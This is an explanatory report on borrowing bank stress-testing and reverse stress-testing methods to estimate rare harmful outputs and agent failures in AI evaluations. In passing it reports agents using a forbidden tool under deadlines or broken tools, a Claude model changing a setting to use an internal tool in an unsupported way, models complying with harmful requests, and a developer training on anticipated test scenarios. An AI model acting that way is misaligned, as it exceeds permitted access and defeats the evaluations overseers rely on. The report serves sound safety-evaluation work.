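Jones and colleagues mostly used one exact sentence as a stand-in for harm because measuring the real probability of harm took too many samples. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, an evaluator needs tens of thousands of answers to estimate the rate for a single query. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of answers needed by using importance sampling, a standard method for studying rare events.

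They first create an unsafe version of the model by steering its activations toward harmful answers. They sample answers from the unsafe version and correct for the fact that it produces harmful ones too often:

*estimated risk = average of [ (probability of the answer from the original model / probability from the unsafe version) × harm ]*

*Harm* is 1 if a judge model labels the answer harmful and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the unsafe version gives harmful answers half the time, and each harmful answer is 5,000 times less likely to come from the original model. In 500 samples, about 250 are harmful, and each counts as 1/5,000. The estimate is 250 × (1/5,000) / 500, or one in 10,000. An evaluator who took 500 answers from the original model would probably see no harmful ones.

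Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The unsafe version must be able to give every harmful answer the original might give, or the estimate will miss some. So they blended the two models, for example by having the unsafe version write the first few words and the original write the rest.

Their results also show how much a test can miss when it checks only one answer per request. They gave five fairly small open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When each model gave only its most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both complied with 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 answers to each request, Llama had complied at least once on 74% of the requests and Qwen on 64%. Some of that increase may come from errors by the judge. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for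 about 63% of requests even if the model never complied.

Small changes in wording also affected how likely a model was to answer harmfully. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request in 25 ways, without trying to get around the safety training. One request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering the original harmfully, but a 19% chance with the worst rewording. A precise estimate for one request is therefore a poor guide even to rewordings of it.

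With estimates for many queries, an evaluator can forecast the worst case among new ones. If a share *F* of queries has a risk below some threshold, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds it is:

*1 − Fⁿ*

For example, if 99.9% of queries are below the threshold, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 queries will be above it. Angell and colleagues estimated *F* from 30% of their reworded requests and predicted the worst risk among the other 70% quite accurately. But they seem to have divided the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request probably ended up in both groups. Predicting the risk of new requests would be harder. The method also requires access to a model's internals, and they tested it only on single answers from models that don't reason at length before replying, not on agents.

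Williams and colleagues suggest applying the same idea to conversations. A developer could replay more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then weight the results by how common such conversations are. That would give much better estimates of how a model behaves when tools fail or users are impatient, as long as the records contain such cases. If a new model is the first to have a certain tool, there are no old conversations in which that tool failed, and developers can't use the records to estimate how often it will.

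## How should stress scenarios be chosen?

Past conversations can't show how a model will handle an outage worse than any in the records, so evaluators also need to choose scenarios themselves. Bank supervisors regularly do this for stress tests. They learn little from a mild scenario because every bank passes, but if the scenario is wildly unlikely, banks can dismiss the result.

### How bank supervisors choose

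A supervisor can replay a past crisis, ask experts to write a hypothetical one, or have a statistical model generate scenarios. A past crisis is known to be possible, but the next one may look different. Experts can include new dangers, but only the ones they think of. A model can search thousands of combinations, but it relies on relationships estimated from past data.

The usual rule is that a scenario should be "severe but plausible". *A Severity Function Approach to Scenario Selection* (Mokinski, 2017) calls a scenario severe if it would probably hurt the financial sector, and plausible if its probability isn't negligible. These requirements conflict because the most damaging scenarios are usually the least likely.

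The first US supervisory stress tests, held in early 2009 during the financial crisis, covered banks with more than $100 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* describes two scenarios, a baseline that followed forecasters' expectations in February 2009, and a more adverse one. The Congressional Oversight Panel (2009) reported that nine of the nineteen banks already had enough capital for the adverse scenario.

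Judge explains why these tests could be both harsh and realistic. Supervisors could base the adverse scenario on hardships the economy was already facing. Congress had also given the Treasury $700 billion, which it could use to rescue any bank that needed more capital and couldn't raise it from investors. Without such rescue money, supervisors hesitate to run a public test that might expose a weak bank and make a crisis worse. AI developers may have a similar reason to avoid harsh tests, since a bad result shortly before a release can force a delay.

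### One scenario or many?

All nineteen banks faced the same two scenarios in 2009, which made their results comparable. But a shared scenario can leave out a current risk. In 2023, the Federal Reserve's main scenario had interest rates falling, as they usually do in a recession, even though central banks were then raising them quickly to fight inflation. Testing banks against both falling and rising rates takes at least two scenarios. In 2024, the Fed added two exploratory scenarios that didn't affect how much capital banks had to hold, which made it easier to test unusual conditions.

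Scenario design is still controversial. In *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), the Federal Reserve invited public comment on its models and on changes to its scenario design policy. It also asked for comments on the 2026 scenarios. In the final adverse scenario, US unemployment reaches 10%, house prices fall by about 30%, and share prices fall by about 58% in three quarters.

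According to the Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments and Summary of Changes* (2026), one commenter said that the proposed scenario was too severe and that its variables interacted implausibly. The Fed replied that no two recessions have been identical and that a scenario can include events with no historical precedent.

The Fed also wants the test to be harsher after a boom. Under a rule it has proposed, the test would assume that share prices fall by 50%, plus half of the previous year's rise or minus half of the previous year's fall, with the adjustment capped at 10 percentage points. After a 16% rise, the assumed fall would be 58%. This would counter the tendency of capital rules to loosen in good times.

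The Federal Reserve accepts that setting the overall severity of its scenarios in advance gives less weight to a particular year's most pressing risks, but it values the predictability. Predictability is less attractive in AI testing, because a developer that expects a scenario can train its model on it, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Measuring plausibility

The commenter's complaint about how the variables interact raises a separate problem from the size of any one shock. A combination can be implausible even when each part of it is fairly ordinary. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a scenario lies from average conditions, allowing for how the factors usually move together. Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009), in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, use it as their measure of plausibility:

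*Maha(r) = √[ (r − μ)ᵀ × Cov⁻¹ × (r − μ) ]*

- *r* is the scenario, written as a list of values for factors such as GDP and interest rates.
- *μ* is the list of expected values for the same factors.
- *Cov* is the covariance matrix, a table that records how much each factor varies and how each pair moves together. Multiplying by its inverse, *Cov⁻¹*, does the job that division does for a single number.
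- *ᵀ* turns a column of numbers into a row, so that the multiplication gives a single number.

With one factor, the result is the number of standard deviations from the average. With two factors, *x* and *y*, each measured in standard deviations from its average, and a correlation of *ρ* between them, the formula becomes:

*distance = √[ (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²) ]*

Suppose unemployment and share prices have a correlation of −0.6. A scenario with unemployment two standard deviations above average and share prices two below has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.2. If both are two standard deviations above average, the distance is 4.5. The individual moves are the same size, but the second scenario is much less plausible because unemployment and share prices usually move in opposite directions.

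Breuer and colleagues set a maximum distance and search for the most damaging scenario within it. They tried this on a sample portfolio of €1 million in loans to 100 borrowers, who owed either euros or Swiss francs. The table shows the bank's expected profits on loans to borrowers rated B+ under a 3% fall in GDP, which has a distance of 5.42, and under the worst scenario at the same distance.

| Currency of the loans | Normal conditions | GDP falls by 3% | Worst equally plausible scenario |
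|---|---|---|---|
| Euros | €16,000 | €14,249 | €13,291 |
| Swiss francs | €16,001 | €15,950 | −€98,101 |

The main danger to the franc loans is a sharp rise in the franc, which increases what borrowers owe in euros. In the worst scenario, the bank loses nearly 10% of what it lent in francs, more than the 8% it had to hold as capital. A supervisor who tested only the fall in GDP would miss this danger and conclude that the franc loans were safer.

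A mild version of a scenario can also be a poor guide to a severe one. For the franc loans, the worst small change in the exchange rate was a fall in the franc, while the worst large change was a rise.

The method needs a reliable estimate of how the factors vary and move together, and those relationships can change in a crisis. It also assumes that the factors follow an elliptical distribution, a family that includes the bell curve. AI evaluators have no such distribution for most of the conditions they want to test.

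### What an AI evaluator can vary

PropensityBench varies six kinds of pressure, all through messages. An evaluator can also change the conditions in which the agent works.

| Factor | Calm version | Stressed version |
|---|---|---|
| Time | No deadline | A deadline that the permitted method can barely meet |
| Tools | They work | They fail sometimes, or always |
| Budget | Enough money and computing time | The agent runs out before it finishes |
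| Threats | None | The company plans to replace the agent |
| Oversight | Someone checks important actions | Nobody answers, or someone approves everything |
| Adversary | None | A file contains hidden instructions |
| Length | 10 steps | 100 steps |

For each factor, the evaluator also has to decide whether the AI can still succeed honestly. A tool that fails twice and then recovers should count as a different level from one that never works.

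A stress scenario specifies only some factors, so the evaluator has to fill in the rest. Breuer and colleagues show that the most plausible choice is to set the remaining factors to their expected values given the specified ones. A simulated outage should therefore include whatever usually accompanies outages, perhaps slow responses and repeated questions from users. Leaving everything else calm could make the test less realistic and too easy.

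### Separating a deadline from a broken tool

To find out which kinds of stress matter, an evaluator can use a factorial design, which tests every combination of them. Three kinds of stress at two levels each give eight combinations.

Suppose an agent has to move customer records to a new system with an approved tool. A second tool would also work, but company rules forbid it because it exposes private data. The evaluator varies whether the approved tool works, whether there is a deadline, and whether a manager sends three follow-up messages. The messages ask in neutral terms how the work is going, and if there is a deadline, they also mention it.

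Every run has the same maximum length, and the agent can stop and report a problem at any time. The task is long enough that an agent with a working tool is still busy when the messages arrive. The table shows how often the agent uses the forbidden tool; these rates are invented.

| Deadline and messages | Approved tool works | Approved tool broken |
|---|---|---|
| No deadline, no messages | 1% | 6% |
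| No deadline, neutral messages | 1% | 15% |
| Deadline, no messages | 2% | 10% |
| Deadline, messages that mention it | 3% | 25% |

To measure the effect of the deadline, the evaluator compares cells that differ only in the deadline. The four differences are 1, 2, 4 and 10 percentage points, an average of 4.25. The same method gives an average of 12.25 points for the broken tool. These averages don't show how the two stressors interact. The deadline adds an average of 1.5 points when the tool works and 7 when it doesn't.

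The top-left cell, at 1%, is the calm condition. Without it, an evaluator might mistake the 6% in the next cell for normal behavior, when the broken tool accounts for five of those six percentage points. PropensityBench does not include a calm cell.

Neutral messages alone raise the rate from 6% to 15%, so nine of the 19 points between the 6% and 25% cells could come from simply asking again. Adding the deadline to the messages accounts for the other ten. Without the neutral-message cell, an evaluator might also mistakenly attribute all 19 points to deadline pressure.

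Testing one factor at a time would miss most of the danger. Compared with the calm cell, breaking the tool adds five points, a deadline adds one and neutral messages add none, for a total of six, but all three together add 24. Breuer and colleagues found a similar pattern in loans. In one of their worst cases for the franc loans, the factors taken separately explained only about 66% of the loss, and the rest appeared only when the factors moved together.

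Measuring these combined effects takes more runs. With 200 runs in each cell, or 1,600 in all, the margin of error would be roughly 2.5 points for the average effect of the deadline, but 8 points for its effect when the tool is broken and the manager keeps writing. These margins hold only if the runs are independent. Running 200 different tasks once in every cell would come closer to independence than running one task 200 times, and the results would apply more widely.

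The number of cells also grows quickly as factors are added. The seven factors in the earlier table would give 128 cells, even with only two levels each. Flood and Korenko's *Systematic Scenario Selection* suggests testing banks with a sparse but well-spread grid of scenarios to reduce blind spots. It describes this as a middle ground between ordinary stress testing and reverse stress testing, which works backward from a failure. An AI evaluator could likewise test a balanced selection of cells, then run all the combinations of the factors that seem to matter most.

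### Plausibility without a probability distribution

A factorial design measures how each combination of conditions affects the agent, but not how likely that combination is in real use. Evaluators can't estimate a covariance matrix for combinations that nobody has recorded, but they can use people's ratings of realism, usage logs and incident records instead.

People can rate how realistic any scenario seems, even one that involves a tool nobody has used yet, but their ratings don't measure how often it happens. A clumsy description of a common problem might score lower than a polished description of a very rare one. Ratings are most useful for finding details that could show the AI it is being tested, such as a manager who writes like a character in a film. A low rating is a better reason to rewrite a scenario than to drop it.

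Logs show how often each stress occurs, which the evaluator needs to know to combine failure rates from different conditions into an overall rate. They can also show which stresses occur together, much as the covariance matrix does for a bank. Suppose that tools fail in 2% of sessions and users are in a hurry in 5%. If these were independent, both would occur in 0.1% of sessions. But if users are in a hurry in 30% of the sessions where tools fail, perhaps because the failures have put them behind schedule, the figure is 0.6%.

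However, logs have the same gaps that limit deployment simulation, and a developer may be unable to share them with outside evaluators.

Incident records can show that a combination of conditions is possible even if it's too rare to appear in a sample of logs. They usually don't show how often the same combination occurred without causing harm, so they can't provide a failure rate. People also have to notice an incident before they can report it, so dramatic failures are more likely to be recorded than subtle ones.

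Logs are the best guide to common conditions, and past incidents can add rare ones. Past frequency is a much weaker guide to attacks, because attackers adapt. For these, evaluators should consider how much effort an attack would take and what the attacker would gain.

### Odd configurations that arise by accident

Real use of AI models can be strange, which weakens the common objection that stress tests are too strange to be realistic. Some programmers leave a coding agent running overnight in a loop that keeps sending it the same prompt until the task is done. The agent then faces a long task, repeated requests and no oversight, although the programmer may only have wanted to save time.

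Software faults can create other combinations that test designers would not think of. Users have reported that some Gemini models got stuck repeating that they were about to act until they ran out of tokens. An agent without a search tool or today's date may mistake real recent events for fiction. If it then acts as though nothing has consequences, a missing date in its system prompt could make an ordinary task risky.

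Anthropic described a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 used an internal tool in an unsupported way. To do this, it had to change a setting whose name included "DO_NOT_USE_FOR_SOMETHING_ELSE_OR_YOU_WILL_BE_FIRED". A person rating test scenarios for realism might well have rejected that name as absurd.

An evaluator could find more such cases by starting with a real configuration and introducing one fault at a time, such as deleting the date, sending a message twice, cutting off a tool's output or removing a permission halfway through the task. Software engineers call this fault injection. Nobody has to invent a dramatic story, so the agent may have fewer reasons to suspect a test.

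### Scenarios for agents in finance

Financial firms have begun to adapt stress testing to the agents they use. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, proposes deriving the tests from a precise statement of what an agent may do. The statement covers how independently the agent works, its setting, the actions it can take and the controls that limit it. Each part implies tests that the agent could fail. For example, a market research agent should refuse instructions about margin calls (demands that an investor add money to cover possible losses).

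They also sort actions into twelve classes, from reading data to moving money and creating other agents, largely by how hard the actions are to undo. Evaluators can use these classes to grade severity. For example, drafting a bad email for someone to review is less serious than sending a payment that nobody can reverse.

Hsu and colleagues would also test human oversight. If reviewers approve everything without looking, the agent is working more independently than its settings suggest. One check is to insert harmless but incorrect proposals and count how many the reviewers catch.

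The draft also separates tests in a firm's own environment from tests that compare firms. For comparisons, an independent assessor would use a shared environment with hidden scenarios that change over time. Hiding the scenarios makes it harder to train an agent to pass them. Using both kinds of test addresses the same tradeoff that bank supervisors face with shared scenarios.

Aveni, a company that sells AI governance software to financial firms, proposes four classes of scenarios:

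- questions on the boundary between information and regulated financial advice
- customers who show signs of vulnerability, such as bereavement or money problems
- prompt injection
- errors that an agent repeats every time the same situation arises

Of the classes in Aveni's list, only prompt injection necessarily involves an attacker. The last class matters because an agent could give thousands of customers the same bad answer before anyone noticed. Aveni recommends drawing scenarios from real customer conversations labeled by compliance experts. Its commercial interest is a reason for caution. The list also has no category for deadlines or failing tools.

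Official calls for AI stress tests can be about financial stability rather than whether a particular model breaks rules under pressure. *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, a report by the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee published on January 20, 2026, recommended that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms' conduct, run "AI-specific stress testing" to prepare firms for market shocks caused by AI.

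Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, agreed that stress tests and scenario analysis are useful for understanding AI risks. *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, her letter, says that the Bank is analyzing AI scenarios to inform its broader stress testing and is working to include them in cyber and operational tests. This is more cautious than the commitment to introduce AI-specific stress tests that Aveni describes.

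The Bank is also working with partners abroad to develop simulations of AI trading agents, to learn when the agents might all buy or sell at once and make a crisis worse. Breeden adds that researchers could explore how to design the agents' goals to prevent this. This herding could happen even if every agent followed its rules, so a test for it would need many agents trading in the same market.

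## How does reverse stress testing work, and can it be applied to AI?

In a reverse stress test, the tester picks an unacceptable outcome, such as a bank falling below its minimum capital, and searches for the most plausible scenario that would cause it. An ordinary stress test works in the other direction, from a chosen scenario to an estimate of the damage. Reverse stress tests are useful when nobody knows which scenario to worry about, as is often the case with AI agents.

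### Exercises with real banks

In 2024, New Zealand's central bank replaced its usual test of banks' solvency with a reverse stress test, described in *Exploring vulnerabilities through reverse stress testing* (Adams-Kane, 2024). Each bank started from a target level of capital, wrote a plausible scenario suited to its own business and modeled the result. It then adjusted the scenario's severity until the result roughly matched the target.

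Thirteen banks took part, according to Good Returns' *Banks asses what stressors could destroy capital buffers* (2024). Conditions generally had to be harsher than the central bank's own stress scenarios to push the banks' capital below the regulatory minimum. That is somewhat reassuring, but the banks used their own models, and a model that underestimates the effect of bad conditions makes a bank look more resilient than it is.

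Interest.co.nz reported that most of the banks included a geopolitical event, while others considered another pandemic or a natural disaster. Several concluded that a combination of events was the most likely cause of a breach. Despite these different triggers, a few factors, mainly unemployment and property prices, drove the large credit losses. A bank can prepare for changes in these factors without knowing what will cause them. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand also scheduled a reverse test of life and health insurers for 2026.

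The European Central Bank's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) describes a larger exercise with 110 banks. Each bank had to find a geopolitical scenario that would lower its capital ratio by at least three percentage points, for example from 15% to 12%. The ratio is a bank's highest-quality capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. The ECB based the three-point target on the past 15 to 20 years. In years when a country's banks lost capital, the median loss was about 2.25 to 2.5 points, so three points is conservative but not extreme. The banks couldn't assume any new government support.

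Their scenarios included wars, sanctions, energy shortages and cyberattacks, and about a quarter of the banks mentioned a conflict in the Middle East. The ECB had asked each bank for the scenario most relevant to it, which need not be the most likely one, so this figure doesn't show how many banks expected such a conflict.

Some banks needed much larger shocks than others to lose the same share of capital. The ECB points out that a bank that needs an implausibly large shock may have a low-risk business or a model that isn't sensitive enough, so the size of the shock alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

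The ECB also asked how the banks would respond. For example, 59% said they would suspend or cut dividends, and 40% said they would sell portfolios or other assets. The ECB found some of these plans too optimistic, because many banks would try to sell at the same time.

### Finding the most plausible route to a loss

In a simple case, a formula gives the most plausible scenario. Suppose a bank's loss depends on a rise in unemployment and a fall in house prices, each measured in standard deviations from its average. The loss is twice the rise in unemployment plus the fall in house prices, and a loss of 6 is unacceptable. Many combinations produce that loss. The most plausible is the one with the smallest Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a combination is given how the factors normally move together.

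For any number of factors, the problem is:

*minimize xᵀΣ⁻¹x, subject to wᵀx = c*

- *x* is the scenario, a list of how far each factor moves from its average.
- *Σ* is the factors' covariance matrix.
- *w* lists how much loss each factor causes per unit.
- *c* is the unacceptable loss.

The expression *xᵀΣ⁻¹x* is the squared distance, and minimizing it also minimizes the distance. At the best scenario, the direction in which the squared distance rises fastest must line up with the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Otherwise, the tester could move to a more plausible scenario with the same loss. For some number *λ*, this condition gives:

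*Σ⁻¹x = λw, and therefore x = λΣw*

Putting this into *wᵀx = c* gives *λ = c / (wᵀΣw)*, so the most plausible scenario and its distance are:

*x⋆ = cΣw / (wᵀΣw)*

*distance = c / √(wᵀΣw)*

In the example, *w* is (2, 1) and *c* is 6. If the two factors have a correlation of 0.5, *Σw* is (2.5, 2) and *wᵀΣw* is 2 × 2.5 + 1 × 2 = 7. The most plausible scenario is therefore 6/7 × (2.5, 2), or about (2.14, 1.71), at a distance of 6/√7, or about 2.27.

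In the bank's most plausible scenario for this loss, unemployment is 2.14 standard deviations above average and house prices are 1.71 below. House prices cause only half as much loss per standard deviation, but they move almost as far because they usually fall when unemployment rises. If only unemployment moved, it would have to rise 3 standard deviations to cause the same loss, and the scenario's distance would be 3.46.

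If the factors follow a bell curve, the bank has about a 1.2% chance of losing 6 or more. The chance of a scenario at least as unusual as *x⋆* is higher, at 7.6% for two factors. This figure follows from a standard result, noted in *A Triptych Approach for Reverse Stress Testing of Complex Portfolios* (2019), that the squared distance has a chi-squared distribution when the factors follow a bell curve. Only about 15% of these unusual scenarios cause the unacceptable loss. In many of the others, unemployment falls or house prices rise.

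The answer depends heavily on the correlation:

| Correlation | Most plausible scenario | Distance | Chance of losing 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (2.14, 1.71) | 2.27 | 1.2% |
| 0 | (2.40, 1.20) | 2.68 | 0.4% |
| −0.5 | (3.00, 0) | 3.46 | 0.03% |

The tester also shouldn't treat the most plausible scenario as a forecast. With a correlation of 0.5, moving both factors by 2 standard deviations also costs the bank 6, and this scenario is almost as plausible, at a distance of 2.31. *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (2026) therefore adds a set of nearby scenarios that would also use up too much capital.

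*Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios* (Sparviero and Viola, 2026) applies a similar idea to investing, starting with a shock to one type of asset. If returns follow a joint bell curve, the most likely scenario for the other assets is their average value given that shock. For markets that don't fit this assumption, the paper proposes methods that rely more on past observations.

### Searching simulated futures

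Real banks' losses don't rise in a straight line, and a crisis unfolds over years. In *Stress testing with multiple scenarios*, Aikman, Angotti and Budnik (2024) accounted for both with a model of 19 euro area economies and about 90 banks. They simulated many possible futures from the end of 2022, using shocks drawn from past data, and picked out those in which the banking system's capital ratio fell from 15.2% to 10% or lower.

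| Time allowed | Chance of reaching 10% | Typical scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.2% | Inflation jumps, interest rates rise and asset prices fall |
| 3 years | 2.8% | A deep recession |
| 5 years | 9% | A longer, shallower recession |

The most plausible route to the same outcome therefore depends on how long it has to develop. A supervisor who tested only a three-year recession would miss the danger from sudden inflation, although Aikman and colleagues warn that a chance of 0.2% is too small to interpret meaningfully. The 9% may be too high, because banks in the model can't raise new capital.

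They also found that a moderate slowdown had little effect on capital, but beyond a certain point, a slightly worse economy did much more damage. A supervisor can't find that point by testing a mild recession and scaling up the result.

### Starting from an AI failure

An evaluator can apply the same method to an AI agent by naming a harm, setting the rate at which it becomes unacceptable, and searching for the mildest or most plausible conditions that produce that rate. The harm has to be observable, such as the agent sending private data outside the company. "Unsafe behavior" is too vague because the results would depend on what the grader considers unsafe.

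The evaluator needs a rate because an agent can behave well in one run and badly in the next under the same conditions. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) similarly says that a scenario may need repeated trials. It also recommends that each test case specify the starting conditions, the expected and observed behavior, and the objective violated.

Consider again the agent that moves customer records, with its approved tool and its forbidden one. Suppose the company decides that using the forbidden tool in 10% of runs is unacceptable. In the invented results for that agent, three combinations reach this rate:

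- The approved tool is broken and there is a deadline (10%).
- The approved tool is broken and a manager sends neutral messages (15%).
- The approved tool is broken, there is a deadline, and the manager's messages mention it (25%).

If the company's logs show that a broken tool and a neutral message, such as a manager asking how things are going, occur together five times as often as either of the other combinations, that combination is the most plausible route to failure. Someone writing a severe scenario might have picked the last combination and overlooked this one. All three involve a broken tool, so the company could start by making the agent stop and report when the tool fails.

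To find the mildest conditions that produce the unacceptable rate, an evaluator needs a way to rank conditions by severity, but doesn't need logs. The evaluator can lengthen an outage step by step until the agent reaches that rate. Different kinds of stress are harder to rank, such as a two-hour outage and a one-hour deadline.

This method can also help compare models that all pass or all fail a standard scenario. The evaluator can measure how long an outage must last before each model reaches the unacceptable rate.

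When many factors can vary, a program has to search for the scenarios. It generally proposes a scenario, runs the agent several times, scores the result, and uses the score to choose what to try next. The score should reward plausibility as well as failure, or the search may drift toward scenarios that would never occur. *SafeSearch* (2025), which tests agents that search the web, automates part of this process. A language model turns a description of a risk into a realistic, high-impact scenario, which later steps develop into a test case. Like a reverse stress test, the method starts with the risk, but it looks for high impact rather than the mildest conditions that cause a failure.

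A large search can also produce false alarms. Suppose a program tries 1,000 scenarios ten times each, and the agent's true failure rate is 2% in all of them. There is about a 58% chance that in at least one scenario the agent will fail three or more times out of ten, an observed failure rate of 30% or higher. The evaluator should therefore rerun the worst scenarios and estimate their failure rates from the new runs alone.

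### How much pressure before a model fails?

PropensityBench includes part of a reverse stress test, because it records how many messages an agent receives before it uses the forbidden tool. Sehwag and colleagues average this number to get a "resilience" score from 0 to 12, where 0 means the agent failed before the first message.

The resilience score covers only the runs that failed, so runs in which a model never used the forbidden tool don't raise its score. A model that failed once in a thousand runs, before any message, would score 0. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a model rarely fails. GPT-4o has the highest score, 5.8, but failed in 46.1% of scenarios, while o3 scored 2.5 and failed in 10.5%.

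Researchers who study survival times have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They know only that these patients survived past the end, and leaving them out would make survival look much worse than it is. One simple correction here is to count every run without a failure as 13, one more than the number of messages. The last column of the table applies this correction in an independent calculation based on the published averages.

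| Model | Runs that failed | Average level, failed runs only | Average level, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 10.5% | 2.5 | 11.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.2% | 1.8 | 11.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 22.9% | 4.5 | 11.1 |
| GPT-4o | 46.1% | 5.8 | 9.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.0% | 1.1 | 3.6 |

GPT-4o now ranks below o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 2.5 32B. The number 13 is arbitrary, since some surviving runs might never have failed, but a higher number would only widen the gap between GPT-4o and those three models.

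A reverse stress test would instead measure the lowest level of pressure at which failures become unacceptably common. If the limit is failure in 20% of scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Pro exceeds it before the first message, failing in 37.1%. GPT-4o starts at 4.7% and exceeds the limit at some point during the twelve messages, while o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 stay below it to the end. Like the resilience score, this measure can't separate the effect of the messages from the effect of repetition.

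### The argument for reverse testing of agents

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, argue that reverse stress testing suits AI agents particularly well. Of the banking methods they compare with AI equivalents, it is the only one they expect to matter more for agents than for banks. Nagaraj and Lee both work in the US Federal Reserve System, but they write in a personal capacity and describe the work as preliminary.

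They argue that a bank's losses depend largely on the economy, which doesn't adapt to the bank's defenses, so past defaults help predict future ones. An agent's worst failures are more likely to come from attackers, who do adapt. Future attacks may therefore go beyond those on record, and nobody can list all the dangerous scenarios in advance. But a company can usually say which outcomes it couldn't accept, so it can start from those.

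For attacks, Nagaraj and Lee judge scenarios by the effort, skill and risk of detection they involve, rather than by plausibility. An attacker chooses a scenario deliberately, so its past frequency matters less. The most worrying scenario does the most harm relative to the effort, skill and risk it requires. In their simulation of a customer service agent, worsening one condition at a time usually broke only some of the limits on harm. Moderately worsening all the conditions together broke every limit, with harm at 1.5 to 2.3 times the permitted level.

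They also work backward from the number of customers. In the simulation, the agent can make large transfers that nobody can reverse. Human review lowers the chance of a catastrophic transfer to about 6.6 in 10,000 sessions, which meets a limit of one in 1,000. But with a million sessions a year, this would mean about 660 catastrophes. A company willing to accept only one a year would need a rate of one in a million. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that a company should make such transfers impossible for the agent instead of relying on review.

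The numbers are illustrative, but the arithmetic applies to any service with many users. The stronger claim, that only prevention can work against irreversible harm, depends partly on an assumption in the proofs that review can't stop an irreversible action. In practice, review can happen before the action, as when a bank requires a second person to approve a payment before sending it.

The argument from unlisted scenarios also has a weakness, because evaluators who can't list the dangerous scenarios can't be sure that a search covers them. Reverse testing spares them from guessing which combination of conditions is dangerous, but someone still has to choose which conditions to vary. For example, a search that varies outages, deadlines and messages won't reveal that an agent misbehaves when today's date is missing from its prompt.

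The argument is also weaker for operational pressure than for attacks. Outages and deadlines don't adapt to an agent's defenses, and companies can record how often they happen. An evaluator can learn a lot about them from ordinary stress tests, then use a reverse test to look for combinations those tests missed.

### Failure rates, failed searches and plausibility

A search can show that an agent fails under certain conditions, but not how often it will fail in use. Aikman and colleagues could estimate a 2.8% chance because their model generated good and bad futures in roughly the proportions that past data suggest. An AI search concentrates on bad conditions, so if 300 of 1,000 scenarios cause a failure, the 30% mostly reflects which conditions the program tested. To estimate real risk, the evaluator would have to weight the results by how common each condition is.

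A search that finds nothing is even harder to interpret. The rule of three doesn't apply, because the scenarios aren't a random sample of real use. As with the ECB's banks, the agent may be safe or the method may be too weak to break it. For example, a program that changes one condition at a time will never find a failure that requires two changes at once. One way to test the search is to plant a known weakness in a copy of the agent and see whether the search finds it. If the search misses the weakness, a clean result for the original agent is weak evidence of safety. Finding it gives the evaluator some reason to trust the search for similar weaknesses, but not for very different ones.

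People can also disagree about which scenarios are plausible. In the two-factor example, changing the correlation from 0.5 to −0.5 made the loss about 40 times less likely and removed the fall in house prices from the answer. Aikman and colleagues note that the distribution behind the Mahalanobis distance gets harder to specify as factors are added. AI agents usually have no such distribution, so two careful people could pick different scenarios from the same set of failures.

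A developer with a product to release has an incentive to call any damaging scenario far-fetched. The ECB set the size of the loss before its banks began looking for scenarios that would cause it. An AI evaluator and a developer could also agree in advance on which harm to look for, how often it would have to occur to be unacceptable, and what evidence would make a scenario plausible, such as one similar incident in the past year's logs. For attacks, they could instead agree on how much time and skill to assume the attacker has. The developer would then find it harder to dismiss a failure after seeing it.

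## How can stress tests give false comfort?

A weak bank or an unsafe model can pass a stress test because of how the test was designed. People who rely on the result may then take more risk than they would have without a test. Bank supervisors have already made several of the mistakes that AI evaluators are likely to make.

### Old data in the stress model

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are US companies that buy or guarantee home mortgages, about $5.2 trillion of them in mid-2008. From 2002, their supervisor, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), checked every quarter whether they had enough capital to survive ten years of stress. By their own reported figures, they passed all 24 times. In September 2008, the government declared them insolvent, and the Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion.

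Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, rebuilt part of the test to find out what went wrong. The test combined a scenario with a statistical model that estimated losses under that scenario. To check the model separately from the scenario, they gave it the real house prices and interest rates. The model still forecast that only about 0.5% of the companies' standard 30-year mortgages would default within two years. The actual rate was about 2% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008.

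Even a perfect scenario would therefore have produced the wrong answer. OFHEO had fitted the model to mortgages issued between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it. People who borrowed more than 90% of a house's value were about four times as likely to default as those who borrowed less than 60% in data from before 2000, but 16 times as likely in data from 2001 to 2008. Refitting the model every quarter would have cut its errors by about half after 2006.

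The scenario was also too mild. House prices fell by 11% in the test and by 18% in the crash. Frame and colleagues don't fault OFHEO for this, because a national fall that large had no precedent in the data, and preparing for every conceivable crash could cost more than it was worth. But they criticize it for assuming that prices would rise for the first ten quarters, when new loans are increasingly likely to default. With a better model and the actual fall in prices, the test would have shown a shortage of capital almost two years before the companies failed.

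The test was also limited to loans the companies already had. More than half of their mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test in 2005 couldn't have included them.

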